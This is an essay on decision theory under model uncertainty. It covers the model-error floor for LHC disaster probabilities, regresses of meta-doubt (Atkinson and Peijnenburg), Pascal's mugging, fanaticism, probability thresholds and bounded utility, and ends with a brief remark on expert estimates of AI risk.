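In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to putting figures on this kind of doubt. He was responding to a conference talk whose speaker gave at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the LHC safety papers were wrong, and at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if they were. Yudkowsky would have accepted the reasoning without the figures. But no numerical method had produced them, and he sees no reason to expect that events people call "one in a thousand" happen about once in a thousand times. He thinks invented numbers make shaky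 reasoning look authoritative and distract from the more general question of whether to ban every physics experiment whose safety argument might be mistaken.

Yudkowsky also doubted that more research could ever answer the argument. However many papers physicists publish, someone can still say that the analysis might be wrong. He therefore found it disingenuous to suggest that a bit more analysis would make it acceptable to switch the collider on. He gave a 75% probability to his guess that the paper would have contained the same two figures whatever physicists had already published.

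The complaint about invented numbers applies more to the fallback risk than to the flaw rate. Retractions and dosing errors are weak evidence about collider reports, but they are at least real data, and no similar data support the fallback risk. On further research, Yudkowsky is right about anyone who would assign one in a thousand to every safety argument regardless of its quality, but wrong about someone who lowers the figure when an independent argument reaches the same conclusion, because that lowers the floor.

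The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky's rule that numbers should come only from numbers. Most reasoning about social matters doesn't start from measured quantities, so the rule would forbid most estimates. Hanson would instead guess a number and revise it at the slightest sign that it didn't fit his other numbers. He thought the biggest danger was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first guess. He also thought that having to choose numbers helps people find errors in their reasoning.

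In his essay, Yudkowsky says he would be much more alarmed by a device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the LHC. Yet he does not think he could make a million statements as well supported as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. These attitudes conflict, and he would have had trouble noticing that without putting numbers on them. He reasonably refuses to adjust a number just for consistency. Hanson's method needs other figures to check a guess against, and there are few for the fallback risk, so a first guess about it may never improve much.

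### Does doubt need evidence?

In *Advancing Certainty*, the blogger komponisto argues that people worry too much about overconfidence. The post holds that believing a scientific model may be wrong requires a reason, as any other belief does. Past failures such as Kelvin's are a weak reason, because scientists can find their mistakes and avoid repeating them, much as programmers debug code. Once they have done so, the old failures no longer belong in the reference class, or at least count for less.

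A commenter on the post proposed that someone who makes one error in every 100,000 calculations should never assign a probability below one in 100,000. Someone, apparently komponisto, replied that a lower bound on doubt is "a belief like any other" and needs justification too.

Another commenter replied that experiments provide the justification. They show that people's confidence ranges are too narrow on hard problems, and that claims made with 99% confidence turn out wrong about 40% of the time. The response was that this should move physicists' estimates somewhat, but surely not enough to give a marble statue a 1% chance of waving its arm. A further commenter pointed out that someone who saw the statue wave would suspect an elaborate prank, perhaps a one-in-a-million possibility, long before concluding that its atoms had all happened to move together. The physicists' tiny number may be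 right for the atoms, but the chance of *seeing* a wave is far higher because the calculation leaves out pranks.

komponisto is right that a measured error rate does not apply unchanged to better methods. But correcting known mistakes says little about how many unknown ones remain, and a correction can bring in new ones. Ord and colleagues note that Tegmark and Bostrom's repair of the RHIC argument depends on a complex model of planet formation, which could itself be flawed. To claim that debugging has made safety assessments reliable, someone would have to show that recent ones fail less often than older ones. Nobody has enough cases to do that.

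*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* makes komponisto's point more sharply by stating that uncertainty is not evidence. Someone who knows little about a probability cannot rule out values below 10% on that ground, because the true value could be one in a million. This applies to both factors in the floor. It does not mean that a person who is unsure should use the low value, because a decision still has to allow for the high ones.

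### The regress

The model-error argument also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that readers should take reported estimates at face value. In their main example, the method raises a reported estimate of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still 100 times the reported figure. They infer that even serious doubt about the method should not change its results by more than a factor of ten. But a reader who was 99% sure that the method was wrong would get about 10⁻⁸. The calculation also assumes that if the method is wrong, the reported estimate is right, when the method could instead be wrong because it understates the risk.

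Meta-uncertainty, or doubt about one's own estimate of how likely one is to be wrong, seems to have no end. The flaw rate comes from an argument about retractions and arithmetic, and that argument may itself be flawed. Estimating the chance of that requires another argument, which may also be flawed.

*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) discusses an early version of the problem in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Book 1, Part 4, Section 1). Hume argued that every judgement of one's own reliability is only probable and so further weakens the original judgement, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability". The American philosopher C. I. Lewis concluded in 1929 that a probability must rest on something certain. He thought that otherwise one would have to multiply fractions forever and the result would shrink to zero. Bertrand Russell made the same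 argument in 1948.

Like P(X) in the identity, the probability of a claim is the sum of two products, one for the case where its support holds and one for the case where it fails. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that Lewis and Russell had left out the second product, which is the one that gives the model-error floor. Russell admitted the mistake in a letter. Lewis did not believe that including the missing product would stop the total from shrinking to zero, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that it could. Reichenbach died in 1953 without having done so.

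Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove this. In one of their examples, each claim in an endless chain has a probability of 3/4 if the next claim is true and 3/8 if it is false. The first claim then has a probability of exactly 3/5. Their earlier paper, *Probability without certainty* (2005), gives a simpler reason why this probability cannot be zero. If a claim has some chance of being true whether or not the next claim is true, its overall probability must be above zero.

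In most such chains, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg call the usual class, the value at the far end gradually stops mattering. In the exceptional class, the links approach certainty so quickly that this value keeps some influence. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that the same mathematics covers probabilities of probabilities, so it can apply to a safety report.

Let r be the reported estimate, 10⁻⁹, and f the fallback risk, 10⁻³. Suppose that each new level of doubt moves the estimate part of the way towards f. If the nth level has weight wₙ, the new estimate Eₙ is

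Eₙ = (1 − wₙ) Eₙ₋₁ + wₙ f, with E₀ = r

Repeating the step gives

Eₙ = f − (f − r)(1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − wₙ)

The product of the brackets is the share of influence that the reported estimate keeps. The table compares two sets of weights, both starting at 10⁻³.

| Levels of doubt | Every weight 10⁻³ | Each weight a tenth of the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
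| 100 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No limit | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

With constant weights, the estimate converges to the fallback risk and the report no longer affects it. With weights that fall tenfold at each level, almost all the change comes from the first level. The estimate stops short of the fallback risk only if the weights have a finite sum. Weights of 10⁻³/n shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the estimate still converges to the fallback risk of 10⁻³, although it takes about 13,000 levels just to reach 10⁻⁵.

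If the sum is finite, the chain belongs to Atkinson and Peijnenburg's exceptional class. They call this class vicious because the answer depends on an unknown value at the far end of the chain. For a safety report this is the better case, because the value that still affects the answer is the reported estimate, which is known.

The laws of probability don't require the weights to shrink. Someone who insists that *every* argument has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, including arguments about other arguments, must keep the weights constant, and so must ignore all safety reports. This is a strong reason to side with komponisto against a universal lower bound on doubt. We also can't assume that higher-level arguments are more reliable, because the estimate of the flaw rate is much less certain than most of the physics it concerns.

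The better objection to the drift is that it rests on a wrong description of higher-level doubt. If the retraction figures are misleading, the flaw rate is some other number, perhaps 10⁻² or 10⁻⁵, and the floor rises or falls in proportion. Yet each step of the drift moves towards the full fallback risk, as if an error in the estimated flaw rate meant that the physics was certainly flawed.

For a single decision, the mean can stand in for an uncertain flaw rate, provided that the fallback risk does not vary with that rate. Suppose someone considers flaw rates of 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ equally likely. Their mean is about 2.2 × 10⁻³, and 90% of it comes from the highest rate. Multiplying the mean by a fallback risk of 10⁻³ gives a floor of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. Further doubt may change the weights on these rates, but additional levels of doubt do not each add a new hazard. As Atkinson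 and Peijnenburg note, the computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained that probabilities of probabilities can always be rewritten as ordinary probabilities.

The mean is an estimate too, and a sceptic can go on questioning it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher advises stopping such regresses when going further would make no practical difference, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg endorse this advice. That point may be hard to find here, because a small change in the weight on a high flaw rate can move the mean considerably. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses medians because distributions with very long tails gave it unrealistically high means. A flaw rate can't exceed one, so its mean can't either. The median in the example is 10⁻⁴, but using it would ignore the size of the highest candidate rates, which account for most of the expected deaths.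 Evidence that ruled out the 10⁻² candidate would cut the mean, and therefore the floor, by a factor of eight.

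## Does the floor lead to Pascal's mugging and fanaticism?

The floor sets a minimum probability for a catastrophe, but there is no maximum number of lives someone can claim are at stake. Anyone who decides by multiplying the probability by the number of lives may end up deciding on the number alone. This is the danger in Pascal's mugging, where someone who maximises expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) lets a tiny probability of a vast payoff, often asserted without evidence, determine their choice.

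### The mugger's arithmetic

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) gave the problem its name. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers, and even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes tall. Yudkowsky had in mind a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis a lower prior the longer the computer program needed to describe it. Under this rule, a story about magic powers gets a very low prior. But adding another arrow barely lengthens the program and makes the death toll vastly larger, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

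*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story with simpler numbers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would return ten times the contents of his wallet at one in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal puts the chance much lower and refuses. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks for an exact probability, reminding Pascal that "we are all fallible". Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. This is a mistake because the probability no longer falls as the promise grows. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

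The model-error argument also starts from fallibility. If the flaw rate and the fallback risk are both one in a thousand, the floor is their product, 10⁻⁶. For the 6.5 billion people alive when Ord and colleagues wrote, that means 6,500 expected deaths. If 10¹⁶ future lives also depend on humanity's survival, the expected loss rises to 10¹⁰ lives, more than the number of people alive today, without any new evidence about the hazard. Ord and colleagues think the loss of future generations may be the worst part of such a disaster, but they leave it out of their calculations. If they had included 10¹⁶ future lives, their illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths would have required a probability below 10⁻¹³. At a flaw rate of one in 10,000, the fallback risk would then have to be below one in a billion.

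The collider case resembles Pascal's mugging only in part. The mugger can raise the promised payoff at will, and a rising offer is itself a reason to distrust him, whereas a critic's claims don't change how destructive a collider is. A collider could destroy the Earth only through some physical mechanism, which physicists can investigate, while Pascal has no way to investigate the mugger's magic. A good independent safety argument also lowers the floor.

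Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, discuss an example from the philosopher Kaczmarek that suggests this difference matters. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and he will release it if you give him your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance of snow is tiny, but paying him seems more reasonable than paying Bostrom's mugger. Hájek and Jackson doubt that the size of the probability alone can explain why. One plausible explanation is that the medicine exists and people understand how snow forms.

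The difference is only partial, because people who warn of a physical hazard can also raise the stakes by counting more future people. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who asks for a pint of beer and, instead of claiming magical powers, appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. The best reply is probably that refusing the pint is as likely to help humanity as buying it, but that reply doesn't work for a hazard whose mechanism acts in one direction.

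Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability as the stakes rise. If a hypothesis says that one person controls the fate of N others, very few people can be in that position, so the chance of being one of them should fall roughly in proportion to N, and the expected value stops growing. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this "leverage penalty" could lead people to dismiss such hypotheses even when they are probable enough to take into account. The penalty is also hard to apply to the LHC. People deciding whether to run it have ordinary evidence that they live before most of the people who might ever exist, whereas Pascal's only evidence for the Seventh Dimension is the mugger's claim to come from it.

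### The floor in reverse

The same reasoning can support a promised benefit. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, a post by the blogger multifoliaterose, describes an advocate with a model in which a billion-dollar project reduces the risk of human extinction by 10⁻⁵. In this model, avoiding extinction is worth 10²⁵ years of healthy life, so the project is worth 10²⁰ healthy years, or 10¹¹ per dollar.

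When a critic rejects the model, the advocate replies that plenty of smart people believe it, that nothing is obviously wrong with it, and that giving it less than a 10⁻⁵ chance of being right would be overconfident. Even at 10⁻⁵, the project's expected yield is about a million healthy years per dollar, more than any ordinary charity could achieve, unless the project also does harm. By this argument, the critic should fund the project while believing that the model is almost certainly wrong.

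multifoliaterose's main worry is that the argument would support many projects that conflict with one another. Suppose, for example, that physicists might one day create new universes in a laboratory. Someone who expects these to contain mostly happy lives can ask for money to create them, and someone who expects mostly suffering can ask for money to prevent them. Each can demand a 10⁻⁵ chance of being right, and each can multiply it by a practically unlimited number of lives. A donor who grants both demands will favour whichever side claims more lives, so both have a reason to inflate their claims, as the mugger does. Nor can every such model have a 10⁻⁵ chance, any more than every pencilet theory can.

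Error rates support the advocate's argument less than they support Ord and colleagues'. Arguments often contain mistakes, which is a reason to set a high flaw rate for a safety report but not to think that a speculative model has a decent chance of being right. A detailed model can be wrong in many ways and right in only one, so human fallibility is a reason to doubt the advocate's model as well as the critic's rejection of it. Expert error is also no reason to think the fallback risk is high, since that risk is the probability of one particular disaster.

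### Pulling estimates towards the prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, objected to the same step in his 2014 essay on model uncertainty. In his example, someone considers the claim that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, does not feel confident enough to assign it a probability below one in a million, and concludes that the donation saves 10⁴⁴ lives on average. This person has moved from confusion to certainty about an astonishing conclusion.

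Karnofsky instead treats the calculated value of an action as an unreliable measurement and combines it with other evidence, including how much good such actions usually do. In the simplest case, where the errors are independent and follow bell curves, each estimate is weighted by one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose that past donations suggest a value of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new calculation gives 1,000. If the calculation is equally precise, the combined estimate is about 500. If its standard deviation is 100, it gets one ten-thousandth as much weight as the past donations, and the combined estimate is about 1.1. The mugger's claim is so uncertain that it hardly changes the estimate.

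This method adjusts the value of the action, and Karnofsky denies that it means cutting every uncertain probability. He also denies that it rules out work on extinction risks, because taking precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of is a sensible rule. The method therefore weakens the case for caution about colliders less than it weakens the case for paying muggers. It is also incomplete, because Karnofsky works with medians and maximising expected value requires the mean. If the prior gives even a small chance to enormous values, these can dominate the mean however little the new claim adds.

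In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with similar advice. A friend tells Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggings.

Scott Alexander was more worried about probabilities that are too low. In a dispute over AI risk, the journalist Dylan Matthews had suggested that a person's chance of affecting the outcome might be only 10⁻⁶⁷. Alexander called this stupendously overconfident. He noted that in experiments with true-or-false questions, people who claimed only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong were wrong about 5% of the time. To justify claiming one-in-a-million odds of error in a technology forecast, someone would need to make a million equally difficult forecasts and get about one wrong. Alexander is right to reject 10⁻⁶⁷. Being one of eight billion people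 explains about ten of those 67 factors of ten, and it is hard to see what could explain the rest. But the experiments tested questions with two possible answers, so they don't show that every claim deserves a chance of 10⁻⁵. A claim that one donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives is one of countless possible claims about what the donation will do. Karnofsky adds that a low probability need not express confidence, since someone can arrive at one while trusting the underlying model very little.

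### Fanaticism and its alternatives

If the probability can't go low enough to offset the stakes, the remaining option is to change how people weigh tiny probabilities. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the sure good. Expected value theory implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit.

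In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how hard fanaticism is to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth taking. But after 50,000 swaps, the person will almost certainly die that night, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

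There are three ways to respond. A fanatic accepts that the last ticket is better than the first. A timid person refuses a swap along the way, and must hold that the tiny loss of probability in that swap outweighs any increase in the reward. The third way is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

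Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that fanaticism is the least bad choice. He accepts that it seems absurd, but distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. One of his arguments against the alternatives is an "Egyptology" objection, that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect. Suppose the total value of the world has an upper limit. If ancient Egypt and some distant galaxies had gone well enough to bring the world close to that limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty today would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has some version of this problem.

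The case against fanaticism also rests on simple principles. A gamble that pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has infinite expected value, because each possible prize adds one unit, but every prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore trade any prize they won for a new ticket in the same gamble. Beckstead and Thomas prove that all fanatical theories face a similar result, unless they reject the principle that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible case.

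The main reply to Wilkinson is Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). According to Hájek and Jackson, Russell calls the situation "unstable" because some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it. Wilkinson has since defended the ancient Egypt argument against Russell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* continued the debate in *Ethics* in January 2025.

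The model-error argument can justify more work on a collider's safety without fanaticism. The floor of 10⁻⁶ implies 6,500 expected deaths in the present population alone, and a person can care about that without caring about *every* tiny probability. The argument comes closer to fanaticism when it relies on 10¹⁶ future lives to make a risk of 10⁻¹³ unacceptable.

Ord and colleagues try to avoid taking sides by saying that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, whether or not one is risk-averse. Someone who is timid about very large losses would deny this. But Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for harms than for benefits, since an additional bad life does not seem to matter less when there are already many.

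### Ignoring small probabilities and limiting value

One way to be timid is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day, a risk such a man disregards. The philosopher Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the approach, sets it far below one in a million. A catastrophe at a floor of 10⁻⁶ is ignored under Buffon's rule but counts in full under Monton's. The reported estimate of 10⁻⁹ does not change either result.

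These rules are very sensitive to the fallback risk, which is the least certain number in the argument. Nobody can tell a fallback risk of 0.9% from one of 1.1%, but with a threshold of 10⁻⁵ and a flaw rate of one in a thousand, the catastrophe doesn't matter at 0.9% and may decide everything at 1.1%.

The verdict can also depend on how the outcomes are described. Suppose the threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a collider has a 10⁻⁶ chance of destroying the Earth, divided equally between black holes, strangelets and vacuum decay. The destruction of the Earth is above the threshold as a single outcome, but if it is split by cause, each of the three outcomes has a probability of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ and would be negligible. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ranking outcomes from worst to best and using the extreme ends of the ranking only to break ties. All three disasters then fall at the same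 end, so it doesn't matter how they are divided.

Their repair still allows risks to build up unnoticed. If the threshold is 10⁻⁵, eleven laboratories that each run an experiment with a 10⁻⁶ risk can all ignore it, but someone deciding for all eleven would face a risk of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and would have to count it. Hájek and Jackson also cite the philosopher Petra Kosonen's argument that people who ignore small probabilities will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

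Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility, the number that a decision rule assigns to each outcome. This stops the mugger, because beyond some point a larger promise adds almost no utility. It would also reduce the weight given to future lives. If no disaster could count as worse than 10¹² deaths, a 10⁻⁶ risk of losing 10¹⁶ lives would count as at most a million expected deaths instead of 10 billion. The limit need not affect the 6,500 expected deaths among people now alive, unless the value of lives starts to level off well before 6.5 billion.

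A limit has strange consequences of its own. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, 10¹⁰ years of happy life already come extremely close to the limit, and a coin toss decides between that life and an hour of misery. The limit implies that a person should refuse to extend the happy life from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so adds one second of misery on tails. The odds are even, so the limit distorts choices that don't involve tiny probabilities.

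### Known and vague probabilities

Thresholds and limits on utility apply equally to measured and guessed probabilities. Many people treat the two differently, including Yudkowsky, who in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* fears a device known to have a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world more than he fears the LHC. He would also worry more about a device with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world than about one that would destroy it if the Judeo-Christian God existed. Karnofsky reacts similarly to benefits. He would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, for an astronomically large N, but would refuse a stranger in the street who claimed to offer the same thing.

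Treating an independent risk on each run differently from the risk of a mistaken theory is defensible when a device is used repeatedly. If the device has an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world each time it runs, a million runs would destroy it with a probability of about 63%. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that physicists have misunderstood nature in a way that makes every run fatal, the probability after a million runs is still one in a million. For a single run, the expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, so this defence fails.

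A vague probability is worth investigating because new evidence may change it a great deal, unlike a known one. But vagueness is a poor reason to give a risk less weight. If it were a good reason, a laboratory could make its experiment seem more acceptable by not studying the danger. The best defence of Yudkowsky's reaction is that he really thinks an LHC disaster is much less likely than one in a million, and that his doubt about making a million equally well-supported statements is a bad test of this. In that case he is disputing the size of the floor and doesn't need a special rule about vague probabilities.

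### When the probability is not tiny

Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a technology that threatens the human species. A floor of one in a million would be ten times this limit, so Price's principle is open to the mugging objection wherever a small floor is the only evidence of danger. He grants that the objection is reasonable, and says any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern.

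Price thinks the objection has little relevance to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that experts in the field have claimed are "very far from tiny". A 1% chance of eight billion people dying would amount to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Buffon would not have ignored a 1% risk, and correcting for model error would barely change it. Critics can still argue that the experts' figures are far too high, but that would be a separate objection about the evidence on AI.
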